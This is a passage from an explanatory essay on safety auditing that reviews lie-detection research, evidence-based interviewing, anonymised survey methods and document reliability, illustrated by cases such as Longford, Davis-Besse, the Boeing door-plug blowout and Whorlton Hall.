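Interviewing more people under the same restrictions helps little. The company can remove much of the difficulty by giving staff written permission, before the interviews, to discuss the subject with the auditor. Whether the law protects employees who speak without permission depends on the country and on whom they speak to. An auditor hired by the company may not count as an authority they are entitled to report to.

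### Questions about rules when the danger breaks no rule

An auditor who asks "Does anyone here break the safety rules?" will get a truthful "no" if the rules permit the dangerous practice. The NASA managers who followed the waiver procedure could have given that answer. So could the managers who heard the engineers' objections the night before the launch and didn't pass them on to their superiors. Allinson accepts that they may have had no formal duty to report the objections, but he considers this a grotesque defence, because an emergency can require people to break rules. Senior managers later testified, he notes, that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the objections.

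The auditor would hear quick, confident answers and see well-kept records that support them. She could interview many more people and get the same result. This is probably the easiest cause of denial to overcome, because the staff may not want to hide anything. If she asks what worries them about the next launch, or what the equipment does that its designers didn't expect, they may tell her a great deal.

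### What a perfect lie detector would miss

Suppose the auditor had a lie detector that never made a mistake. It would catch the technicians who skip the gas test but tell her they do it, and a frightened employee who denied a problem he knew about. But it would pass the purchasing clerk, the NASA engineers who believed that eroded O-rings were an acceptable risk, a manager who truthfully said he had broken no rule, and an employee who said he couldn't discuss the matter.

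In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 plants have a serious problem. If staff lie about it at half of those 200 and honestly see nothing wrong at the other half, the machine would expose 100 plants. The other 100 would pass, along with the 800 plants that don't have the problem. A plant that passed would still have an 11% chance of having the problem, compared with 20% before the test.

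## Can better questioning get past a denial?

No auditor can detect every lie, and people are generally poor at telling who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. On average they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised about 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

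They therefore also mistook about 39% of the true statements for lies. Lies were only about 1.2 times as likely as true statements to be judged lies (47.55% compared with 38.66%), so an impression that someone is lying is very weak evidence. Suppose an auditor interviews 100 people, 20 of whom are lying. With average skill, she would suspect about 10 of the liars and 31 of the 80 honest people. Fewer than a quarter of her suspects would be lying, compared with a fifth of everyone she interviewed. Nearly 18% of the people who struck her as honest would also be lying.

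Experience doesn't seem to help much. Bond and DePaulo also looked at people whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges and auditors. In 20 direct comparisons, these professionals did no better than other people. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a dispute over whether a gifted few do much better. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman believe they have found such people, but Bond and DePaulo suspect that most of the high scores come from luck on short tests. Auditors who think they have this gift have probably never had their accuracy measured.

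Seeing a speaker's face adds little to hearing them. People judging whether someone was lying were right 50.5% of the time from silent video, 53% from sound alone and 54% from both. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a later meta-analysis, found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. This is unfair to a technician who explains things badly and favours a manager who speaks to auditors every year.

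### Do serious lies show more?

Critics object that most of the lies in these experiments were trivial, since a student who lies because a researcher asked him to has little to fear if he fails. *Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues, 2009) compared 31 groups of police officers across 23 studies and found them significantly more accurate when the liar had a lot at stake. In *High stakes lies*, 70 police officers and 37 other people watched 36 videos of people lying or telling the truth in an extremely serious real-life situation. The officers were right 72% of the time and the others 68%.

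If an auditor could recognise 72% of lies and 72% of true statements, her suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, which would raise a 20% chance that someone is lying to 39%. That would help her decide whom to interview again, but she could hardly report her suspicion as a finding.

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tested the critics' argument by combining several features of what people said and how they behaved into statistical formulas for detecting lies. They estimated that such formulas would be right about 68% of the time on new statements. Lies were no easier to detect when the speaker was highly motivated or emotional. They suggest this is probably because an honest person under suspicion has just as much to lose, and so looks nervous too.

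This result makes it less likely that people give themselves away when they tell serious lies. It doesn't refute O'Sullivan and colleagues, since only 16 of the 144 samples involved highly motivated liars, and a formula's accuracy isn't the same as a police officer's. An auditor couldn't use such a formula in any case, because to build one she would need many statements made in similar circumstances that she already knew to be true or false.

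Signs of lying that work in one set of cases may also fail in another. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the psychologist ten Brinke and her colleagues found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language could together identify false public appeals with 90% accuracy. When she tested these signs on new cases, they no longer worked. More generally, the simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* suggest that many published signs of lying may look much stronger than they are because the studies were small and journals preferred striking results.

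Auditors can do better than these experiments suggest in one respect, because the judges had to decide on the spot after a statement that typically lasted 52 seconds. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered a lie in real life. These people seldom mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time, and had usually found out days, weeks or months later from physical evidence or from somebody else. An auditor can look for such evidence before the interview.

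### Holding back a record

The strategic use of evidence is an interviewing method that relies on comparing what a person says with something the interviewer already knows. Suppose that the auditor at the chemical plant with the neglected gas detector has written to the supplier. She knows that the plant bought two cylinders of test gas last year, when it should have used eleven. She could then proceed as follows:

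1. She tells nobody at the plant what the supplier said.
2. She asks a technician to describe the start of a normal shift in his own words, without mentioning gas.
3. She asks about details that bear on the record, such as how long a cylinder lasts, who replaces it, and whether the plant has old stock or another supplier.
4. She mentions that she has some information about gas purchases and asks whether he wants to add anything.
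5. She tells him about the two cylinders and asks him to explain.
6. She compares his account with the record, and his first version with his last.

The order matters because a liar adapts to what he thinks the interviewer knows. *Police officers use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that a guilty person who doesn't know what the evidence is tends to contradict it, while an innocent one is usually forthcoming. If the auditor began with the two cylinders, a lying technician could say that they were still using up last year's stock. He can't easily make that excuse after telling her that there is no old stock and that he changes the cylinder every month.

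The gradual disclosure in steps 4 and 5 gives him a chance to change his story. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* reports that liars often do this once they suspect the interviewer knows something, and that they contradict themselves more than honest people do. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, gives an example from police work. The interviewer first says only that he has information about a recent visit to the central station. Later he reveals that a camera filmed the suspect collecting a package from a deposit box there, and gives the date and time. This move from vague to specific worked best at separating liars from honest people.

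In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006) trained some interviewers to hold the evidence back, compared them with untrained interviewers who questioned the same kinds of mock suspects, and concluded that this type of training works. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a more recent review, calls this method by far the most promising for human interviewers. But it counts only eight studies, and considers the method suitable for intensive investigations of one or a few suspects, not for checking large numbers of people.

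In a typical experiment, one group of volunteers commits a mock crime while another does something similar but legal. Staff in an audit differ from these volunteers, though probably not because many of the volunteers are students. Hartwig and Bond found that students' lies were about as detectable as other people's. The situation differs in more important ways:

- A mock suspect has one recent event to hide, and knows that he did it. An employee may be describing hundreds of shifts, and he may honestly consider the practice safe.
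- A mock suspect doesn't know what the interviewer has. Staff know which logs the auditor asked for, because they had to find them for her.
- Mock suspects don't compare notes. After two or three interviews, everyone at a plant may know that the auditor is interested in gas cylinders.

The auditor can reduce the last two problems by using records from outside the plant and doing the important interviews on the same day. She can do nothing about an employee who sincerely believes that nothing is wrong, because he has no reason to avoid the evidence.

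The method also needs a reliable record, which may be more informative than the interview, as the supplier's reply is here. The auditor can still learn from the interviews whether there is an innocent explanation and who knew about the practice. But many unsafe practices leave no record outside the organisation, and without one she has nothing to hold back.

### Questions that nobody has rehearsed

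When several people may have agreed on a story, an auditor can interview them separately and ask about things they are unlikely to have discussed. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which some pairs lied together and others told the truth. The lying pairs' answers agreed as well as the honest pairs' did when the questions were predictable, but less well when interviewers asked unexpected questions, such as where things were in a room. This difference in agreement could be used to classify liars and truth-tellers correctly 60% to 80% of the time, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of between 1.5 and 4.

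For the gas test, the auditor would do better to ask each technician who was in the pump room last week, how full the cylinder was, and what happened to the pumps. Asking where the cylinder stands or which hand turns the valve would help less, because these technicians used to do the test and can all describe it accurately from memory. Honest people also forget details from last week, so a few mismatches would mean little.

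### Protecting the speaker

A frightened employee takes a risk even in a private interview, because the auditor knows who he is and could accidentally reveal what he said. An anonymous survey with room for comments lets him describe the unsafe practice in enough detail for the auditor to check it without knowing who he is. In a small crew, though, the details may still identify him.

Some survey methods protect staff even when they sign their answers. In a list experiment, the auditor randomly divides the staff into two groups. She gives one group four innocent statements, such as "I cycle to work", and asks only how many are true. The other group gets the same four plus "I have seen someone switch off a safety alarm". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.0, about 20% of the staff have seen it.

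Nobody has to say which statements are true, but the result is imprecise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so if the estimate is 20%, the true share could be anything from zero to 40%. The method also doesn't protect anyone who would have to answer "five", because that answer reveals that every statement is true.

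Randomised response uses chance to hide what an individual's answer means. In the example of the plant with 400 staff, 20 people know that the night crew switches off a pressure alarm. The auditor asks all staff whether they know of a disabled alarm, and each person privately rolls a die before answering. Anyone who rolls a one must answer "yes", anyone who rolls a six must answer "no", and everyone else tells the truth.

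Of the 380 people who know nothing, about 63 will roll a one and say "yes". Of the 20 who know, about 17 will say "yes", because only a six prevents it. The auditor therefore gets about 80 "yes" answers, or 20%. If y is the share who say "yes" and t is the share who know of a disabled alarm, then on average

y = 1/6 + (4/6)t

so t = (0.20 − 0.167) / 0.667, which is 5%. She has recovered the right figure without learning who knows. A manager who got hold of the answers couldn't use them against anyone either, since about four in five of the people who said "yes" know nothing about the alarm.

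The dice also make it harder to tell whether there is a problem at all. If nobody knew of a disabled alarm, the auditor would expect 67 "yes" answers, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 52 to 81. Her 80 "yes" answers would suggest a problem, but they wouldn't rule out that every alarm is working.

Asking all 400 people directly might work better. If each of the 20 had a 20% chance of telling her, she would have about a 99% chance of hearing from at least one, who could tell her which alarm to look at. If fear had reduced each person's chance of telling her to 1%, she would have only an 18% chance of hearing from anyone, and the dice would be more attractive. Randomised response is therefore most useful when a problem is common and people are very reluctant to admit it.

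The method also depends on people following instructions. Someone who knows nothing and rolls a one may not want to say "yes" to an incriminating question, and someone who does know may not trust the die to protect them. Both would make the problem look rarer than it is.

### Letting the survey change the answers

The protected method in the Bangladeshi garment experiment, which Boudreau and colleagues call hard garbling, avoids the first of these difficulties because the survey, not the worker, supplies the false "yes" answers. The survey changed a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes" and never changed a "yes", so it lost no genuine complaints. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1965 paper by Warner as a forerunner.

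The firm had agreed to the survey. The researchers explain on VoxDev, a website about development economics, that the firm's senior managers wanted to improve their personnel policies and learn how much harassment there was. An organisation with something to hide might not give an auditor the same access.

According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, researchers randomly assigned the workers to nine groups, which received different combinations of techniques. Hard garbling roughly quadrupled reports of physical and sexual harassment.

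Two gentler measures did much less. Some interviewers built rapport with the worker first, and some surveys left out which team she belonged to. Boudreau and colleagues found that neither measure significantly increased reporting overall, although rapport may have affected men and women differently. Auditors who rely on a friendly manner and a promise to leave out identifying details may therefore get few additional reports. However, a skilled auditor who has spent a week at a site may build more trust than an interviewer can over the phone.

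Because team labels didn't discourage complaints, the researchers could keep the labels and calculate figures for each team. They found that harassment was not limited to a minority of managers, and that victims were often the only ones in their teams.

Figures like these could help a safety auditor decide where to look. Suppose she surveys the plant's 40 maintenance staff about disabled alarms and changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If nobody knows of a disabled alarm, she should see about 8 "yes" answers. If 20 people know of one and all say so, she should see about 24, a difference that chance would almost never produce. But if only one person knows, the expected number rises from 8 to 8.8, a difference she would never notice.

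Even with 24 complaints, she couldn't say which alarm is off, who switched it off, or which complaints are real. The survey deliberately removes the link between a complaint and a person, so she can't go back and ask someone what he saw. The method also doesn't protect the department as a whole. A manager who sees 24 complaints from maintenance will know that people there have talked, and he could punish everyone in the department.

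False complaints are another difficulty. Boudreau and colleagues say only that garbled answers can estimate "reported harassment". If five technicians with a grudge falsely claim that someone has disabled an alarm, their answers raise the total just as honest ones would. An auditor can check a named allegation by inspecting the alarm, but if she has only a total, she has to search the whole department, starting with the alarms that interrupt work most often.

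## What can documents prove, and how do they mislead?

When interviews produce only denials, an auditor usually looks harder at the records. How far she can trust a document depends mostly on who made it, when, for whom, and what they would have lost by including bad news. The table ranks five common kinds of document from weakest to strongest as evidence of what staff actually do.

| Kind of document | What it can prove | How it can be wrong |
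|---|---|---|
| Policies and procedures | That a rule exists and that managers had thought of the danger | Staff may not follow the rule, or may not understand it |
| Reports written for auditors or regulators | What the organisation claims, and who approved the claim | The authors know what the reader hopes to see, and they choose the facts |
| Routine records, such as checklists and sign-offs | That someone made the entry | People make entries late, out of habit, or without doing the work |
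| Messages that staff send while working | What the sender knew or believed at the time | Senders guess, joke, and leave out what the recipient already knows |
| Logs that machines make automatically | That a device registered an event at a certain time | Clocks drift, people borrow badges, and systems delete old data |

This ranking applies to questions about daily practice, not to whether a rule exists. A document's place in the ranking can depend on who will read it. For example, the gas-test log that the technicians at the chemical plant fill in on Fridays is a report written for auditors, although it looks like a routine record.

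### A management system that looked sound

On 25 September 1998, a heat exchanger broke open at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *The Long View on Longford*, the exchanger had become very cold after pumps stopped and cut off the flow of hot oil, and the metal cracked when hot oil flowed in again. The explosions and fire killed two employees and injured eight, and Victoria's full gas supply did not return until 14 October.

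Esso had elaborate safety procedures called the Operations Integrity Management System. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* reported that the royal commission on the explosion called the system "repetitive, circular, and impenetrable" and concluded that important parts of it were defective or not in use. The commissioners also asked why Esso had never done a hazard and operability study (hazop) of the plant. In a hazop, a team works through the design and asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. Exxon, Esso's parent company, found in its own investigation that a hazop might have identified the danger of very cold liquids, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999).

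Clarke (2000), summarising the commission's findings, writes that the management system had become an end in itself and that people at Esso equated improving it with improving safety. A former plant manager maintained that operators knew the danger of losing oil flow, but neither their statements nor their actions on the day of the accident supported him. Clarke also writes that people at the plant commonly ignored alarms and did not report process upsets. An auditor who counted upset reports would have found few and might have concluded that the plant was running well.

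Esso had audited Longford before the explosion. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, an expert witness at the inquiry, told reporters that the general manager's summary of a major safety audit amounted to "everything's OK at Longford". In *Esso failed to learn from previous* (2012), a reposted news report from the hearings, he explained that people dislike passing on bad news, so it drops out as each level of management summarises what it hears from below. If each of four levels left out half of the serious findings it received, only one in sixteen would reach the top.

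But the auditors may also have missed the problems. In *Lessons from Longford*, Hopkins (2000) lists deficient auditing as well as poor communication among the causes. If managers trimmed the findings, the directors could have learned the truth by reading the full audit report. But if the auditors mainly checked that the management system had all its parts, the full report would have been as reassuring as the summary. IChemE's *Key lessons from incidents related to audits* (2021) advises companies to seek assurance about their operations "rather than reassurance that everything is ok".

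A reader could not have learned from Esso's manuals alone whether anyone had used the system to study this plant. People who score AI companies from their published policies face the same limit.

### False statements to a regulator

Documents written for a regulator are usually more specific than policies, so they are easier to check. In August 2001, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked operators of one type of reactor about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid, or head. An operator that didn't plan to inspect the head by the end of the year had to explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in March 2002. Stopping in January would have meant a 45-day shutdown instead of a 34-day one, and higher costs for replacement power.

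The company made its case in five letters. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), it later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements in them. The agreement makes it possible to compare what the company told the NRC with what its own people had on file:

| Claim in the letters | Evidence the company already had |
|---|---|
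| Staff inspected the head under the plant's procedure for boric acid corrosion | A note from 1996 in which the inspecting engineer wrote that the steps "cannot be fully implemented" |
| Staff inspected the entire head in 1996 | A videotape of that inspection, which showed that the small inspection ports made this impossible |
| Staff cleaned the head in 2000, ready for a good inspection in 2002 | The inspecting engineer's knowledge that large deposits remained, and a consultant's letter describing deposits |

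The engineer who wrote the 1996 note and made the videotape also reviewed and approved letters that contradicted them. The company's estimate of the accident risk also relied on the claim about the 1996 inspection. The estimate's author checked the claim with the same engineer, who assured him it was correct. An auditor would therefore have found the claim in the letters, the approvals and the risk calculation, all of which depended on that engineer's word.

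The 1996 material deserved more trust because the engineer produced it while doing the work, before anyone needed to persuade the NRC of anything. *USA v. David Geisen* (2010), the Sixth Circuit appeal court's opinion in a related prosecution, adds that the 1996 inspection lasted only an hour because of limits on the technicians' radiation exposure, and that the camera could not reach the top of the head.

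In March 2002, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor vessel head, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Leaking coolant had eaten away the steel. The US Energy Department's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that they found it by chance while repairing a nozzle. The NRC describes the damage as the near-failure of one of three barriers between the fuel and the environment.

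The cavity proved that the plant had not been safe to run, but not that anyone had lied, since an honest inspector can miss corrosion. Investigators also needed the older documents, because the note and the videotape showed that the engineer had known how little he could see.

The regulator could have found much of this earlier. Good evidence was available, but the people with access to it didn't know what it meant. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an overview, lists warnings such as filters clogged with boric acid and particles of corroded metal. GAO (2004), the report of the US Congress's audit office, reproduces a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head that the NRC's inspector at the plant saw during the 2000 shutdown. Working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that NRC staff knew of the deposits but didn't inspect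 the head or watch the videos, and that neither inspector stationed at the plant had been trained on boric acid.

### A record that nobody made

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, causing minor injuries to seven passengers and a flight attendant. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the plug's four securing bolts were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore loose, but faint outlines of washers showed that someone had once fitted the bolts.

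The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) reconstructs what happened at Boeing's factory in September 2023. Inspectors found five faulty rivets beside the plug, and workers had to remove the plug's bolts and open it so that others could replace the rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and required an inspector to check the result. Investigators found no such record in any system. None of the staff who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

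The investigators had to rely on other documents, which varied in quality roughly as the ranking would suggest:

- Boeing's instruction on removals proved that there was a rule. It was over 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions.
- A contract mechanic stamped the rivets as replaced. On the same day, a Boeing inspector wrote that someone had "just painted over" them. The mechanic said later that he had confused the aircraft with another one.
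- A quality inspector signed off the work in the area after the plug was shut. She told investigators that she had checked the earlier signatures without looking at the aircraft.
- In an online message tracker, staff discussed getting access to the rivets. One entry was a reminder that someone must write a removal record before removing anything.
- A photograph that employees texted to each other on the evening of 19 September shows the closed plug with no bolts in the three places that are visible. They were discussing how to restore the cabin interior, so they had no reason to stage it.
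- Badge logs placed the door manager and four of his team at the aircraft on the morning someone opened the plug. But employees typically didn't badge in at their normal work area, so the logs could not rule out anyone else.

Security video might have settled who did it, but Boeing kept video for only 30 days.

An ordinary check of removal records would not have caught the problem, because an opening that nobody recorded leaves no file. Boeing's system contained records of 62 earlier occasions when staff had opened or removed such plugs, all with the correct paperwork, so an auditor who read every file would have found nothing wrong. To find the unrecorded opening, she has to start from evidence that it happened, such as the rivet order or the tracker messages, and then ask for the matching record. Accountants likewise trace entries back to events to check that the entries are true, and trace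 events forward to entries to check that none are missing.

### When a missing record is informative

A missing record is strong evidence that staff skipped a procedure if following it would almost certainly have produced a record that still existed. Suppose the auditor knows that someone opened a door plug, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they skipped the required procedure. If staff who follow the procedure lose 2% of their records, a missing record is 50 times as likely when they skipped it, and the probability rises to 93%. If they lose half of their records, a missing record is only twice as likely, and the probability rises to 33%. If a system deletes all video after 30 days, the absence of older video is not evidence, because it would be missing whether or not staff followed the procedure.

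By this standard, the missing hazop at Longford was highly informative. A team of engineers could hardly complete such a study without leaving a report, so an auditor who asked for one and didn't get it could be fairly sure nobody had done the study.

A missing record doesn't show why no one made it. The NTSB could not establish whether the person who opened the plug understood that the job needed a removal record. The only member of the door team who had experience opening these plugs was on leave that day, and Boeing's training covered mostly routine tasks.

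### When the auditee selects the documents

Genuine documents can mislead if the auditee chooses which ones the auditor sees. Suppose a plant has 100 maintenance files, 20 of which reveal skipped work. If the auditor picks ten at random, she has about a 90% chance of getting at least one of the 20. If she initially thought there was a 20% chance that the plant had a problem of this size, ten clean files picked this way should lower her estimate to about 2%. But if the plant picks the files, it can easily find ten clean ones among the other 80. She is then as likely to see ten clean files with the problem as without it, so her estimate should stay at 20%.

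A damaging document, like an admission in an interview, remains useful evidence even when the auditee supplied it. An auditor who can't choose the files can at least ask for an index, look for gaps in the numbering, and request copies from suppliers or customers.

A company can also select what auditors see by giving them only the final version of a report. *Slick operator*, a piece of investigative journalism by Hills, describes a lawyer's claim that Esso's internal investigation of the Longford explosion had produced two reports. The first named the missing hazop as a contributing factor, and the second left it out. Esso's lawyers replied that the first was merely a draft. That may be true, and companies revise drafts for good reasons, but an auditor who received only the final version would not have known to ask about the omission. The lawyer said the first report came to light only because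 a coroner had sent police to seize data from the company's computers.

### How often are the records false?

Longford, Davis-Besse and the door plug became famous because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how common misleading documents are. The best large-scale figures come from clothing factories. Sarosh Kuruvilla and colleagues at Cornell University analysed 40,458 audits of working conditions. Their summary in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, reports that about 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, the share was more than half. If the 45% covers all the audits, the share in the remaining countries must have been below 30%.

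The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* gives a slightly lower figure of 41% from Kuruvilla's book, and adds that the data came from one unnamed auditing company and covered 2011 to 2017. Outsiders can't easily check the classification because the researchers signed nondisclosure agreements to get data of this kind. "Unreliable" covers more than forgery, but any such count misses forgeries good enough to fool the people counting.

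The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. A factory whose file looks far better than its neighbours' may therefore be worth a second visit, although a well-run factory would have a similar file.

Clothing factories have unusually strong reasons to deceive auditors, because they can lose orders over a bad result. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits insufficient in preventing & remedying labour rights abuses*, which summarises a Human Rights Watch report, describes double sets of books and consultancies that prepare factories for audits, and says that announcing an audit in advance makes these tactics more likely. Many factories also pay their own auditors, according to AsiaGlobal Online, and an auditor who suspects deception has little power to investigate it. The 45% figure shows that falsification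 can be routine in an industry where audits are common, but given these incentives, it is not an estimate for power stations or AI companies.

### Are paperwork findings worth having?

Even an audit with honest records may focus on trivial matters. "Audit masquerade", by Ben Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examines the corrective actions that follow safety audits. On the forum of *Safeguard*, a New Zealand health and safety magazine, Bateman summarises Hutchinson's research as finding that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede disasters and worked more as a source of comfort. Bateman gives no sample size or rate, so his summary can't show how common the problem is.

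Boeing's history partly supports this criticism. In the year to September 2023, inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, documented 68 alleged violations at the factory, none of which referred to the instruction on removing parts. Typical findings concerned tool control, stray objects and deviations from work instructions.

But the same history is also the best evidence against the criticism. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing reported nine compliance problems involving that instruction to the FAA, and the FAA raised seven more. Some of these problems involved workers removing parts without recording it. The NTSB treats the findings as precursors of the accident, though an outsider could have dismissed them as paperwork problems. Boeing responded with training, alerts and 11 substantial revisions of the instruction over ten years, and the FAA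 accepted each corrective action, but workers went on removing parts without records. Boeing's own audits had found a real weakness, but the corrections failed because the instruction remained too complicated for people to use.

An auditor can judge how serious a paperwork gap is by asking what the missing entry would have led someone to do. The Malaysian factory that made the plug had not recorded the serial numbers of some torque wrenches. Those numbers matter only if a wrench later turns out to be faulty. A record of the plug's removal, by contrast, would have prompted an inspector to check the bolts.

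## How have such audits done where the truth later came out?

The five cases below compare what auditors concluded from interviews and documents with what later came out by other means. Auditors missed the danger at Whorlton Hall and Ali Enterprises but reported at least part of it at Texas City, on the Deepwater Horizon and at Boeing.

| Case | Method, and whom the auditors asked | What they concluded | What later came out |
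|---|---|---|---|
| Whorlton Hall hospital, England, 2015–2018 | Repeated inspections, including conversations with patients and checks of records | "Good" or "requires improvement", with no finding of abuse | In 2019 the BBC filmed staff abusing patients |
| Ali Enterprises clothing factory, Karachi, August 2012 | A visit by two inspectors, and an audit of policies, procedures and documents | The factory met the SA8000 standard | A fire three weeks later killed more than 250 people, many of them behind locked exits |
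| BP's Texas City refinery, January 2005 | A survey of employees, with interviews | Employees thought management valued money most and people least | An explosion two months later killed 15 people |
| Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, March 2010 | Focus groups and interviews with at least 40 workers | Workers often saw unsafe behaviour and feared reprisals | An explosion five weeks later killed 11 people |
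| Boeing, March 2023 to February 2024 | More than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of documents | Senior managers and other staff were far apart on safety culture | A door plug blew out of a new aircraft before the review was finished |

### Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a 17-bed hospital in County Durham for adults with learning disabilities or autism. According to Durham Safeguarding Adults Partnership's *Safeguarding Adults Review on Whorlton Hall* (2022), the hospital was registered to treat people detained under the Mental Health Act, so some patients could be living there against their will. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, inspected the hospital seven times between 2015 and 2019, according to the BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse*.

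In May 2019 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of support workers taunting, intimidating and restraining patients. Prosecutors brought 27 charges against nine staff, and a court convicted four of them in April 2023 (Challenging Behaviour Foundation, *Four support workers found guilty of ill-treating people with learning disabilities*, 2023).

Inspectors had heard allegations four years before the broadcast, which two CQC leaders had to explain to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (transcript published as *Detention of children and young people with learning disabilities and/or autism*, 2019). The draft report on a 2015 inspection recorded that patients had accused staff of bullying, and that a note in one patient's records said the first step after an allegation against staff was to ignore it. But the draft's summary said that patients felt staff treated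 them with dignity, and that the hospital had received only one formal complaint in over a year. Given the note about ignoring allegations, the low number of complaints was no reason for reassurance.

The CQC never published the draft. Its chief executive, Ian Trenholm, told the committee that an internal panel had doubted the report because it contradicted itself. The lead inspector, Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, complained internally, and the official who considered his complaint concluded that the CQC should publish. Instead, a new team inspected the hospital in March 2016 and rated it "good". Paul Lelliott, who led the CQC's mental health inspections, pointed out that the 2016 report referred to the 2015 findings 17 times. The committee's chair, Harriet Harman, replied that the 2016 report left out the bullying.

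Police investigated Whorlton Hall in 2016 and charged nobody. In March 2018 inspectors returned because of whistleblowing and found that staff sometimes worked 24-hour shifts. Patients told the inspectors that they felt safe, according to the CQC's *Independent review into regulation of Whorlton Hall announced* (2019). The inspectors found breaches of two regulations, but the hospital kept its "good" rating from 2017 because the CQC did not revise ratings after partial inspections at the time.

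The CQC therefore failed in two ways. In 2015 its inspectors obtained the allegations, but the organisation gave them too little weight. In 2018 the inspectors didn't obtain any. A detained patient's statement that he feels safe is weak evidence, because he depends every day on the staff he would be accusing and the inspector leaves after a day or two.

The CQC commissioned Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, to review what had gone wrong. She found that a small group of staff had "deliberately misled" inspectors. According to the summary in CQC (2020), she also found that the regulator had followed its own procedures. The inspectors could have followed them more diligently and still missed the abuse.

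Many other outsiders missed the abuse too. The BBC reports that official agencies made at least 100 visits in the year before it came to light. If the abuse went on all year and each visit had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that all 100 would fail was 0.6%. It is much more likely that the visits shared a weakness, and the obvious candidate is that staff behaved well whenever an outsider was present.

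Murphy thought other methods might have worked. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* lists in-depth interviews with patients and their families, CCTV, and interviews with former short-term staff. These staff have seen the place on ordinary days and no longer need the employer's goodwill. Murphy also recommended more unannounced visits and more inspections on evenings and weekends.

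Harman argued that a "good" rating is worse than no rating, because it shields abusers, and Lelliott called this "a very valid point". Murphy's second report would make the rating harder to get. According to Disability Rights UK, a service should not be rated "good" if it can't show how it supports whistleblowing or if it has often used restraint or seclusion.

### Ali Enterprises

The danger at the Karachi factory was much easier to see. Survivors of the fire on 11 September 2012 described locked emergency exits and barred windows, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* records that on 20 August, three weeks before the fire, the factory received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety.

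*Factory cleared for safety before deaths* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that two inspectors visited the factory that August, and puts the number of deaths at nearly 300. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) puts it at over 250 and describes SA8000 as a certificate that companies get after an audit of their policies, procedures and documentation. Such an audit can establish that a factory has a fire policy, but someone has to try the doors to find out whether people can get out.

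Managers can unlock an exit for the day of a visit more easily than they can take the bars off the windows. Everyone who worked in the building would have known which exits were normally locked, whereas only one crew knew about the disabled pressure alarm in the earlier example. The auditors could have discovered the danger by talking to one frank worker, or by walking round the building and asking themselves how they would get out from each place.

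According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, the Italian company RINA issued the certificate, but a subcontractor in Pakistan had done the audit. RINA therefore relied on another firm's account of the factory. The body that accredits SA8000 certifiers began an investigation after the fire, according to its statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. The owners' lawyer cited the certificate in their defence.

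### Two surveys that found a problem

After a fatal accident at BP's Texas City refinery in September 2004, the plant manager, Don Parus, commissioned a consultancy, Telos, to study employees' attitudes because he wanted to know the "brutal facts". According to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, employees ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest. Telos finished the study in January 2005. On 23 March, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

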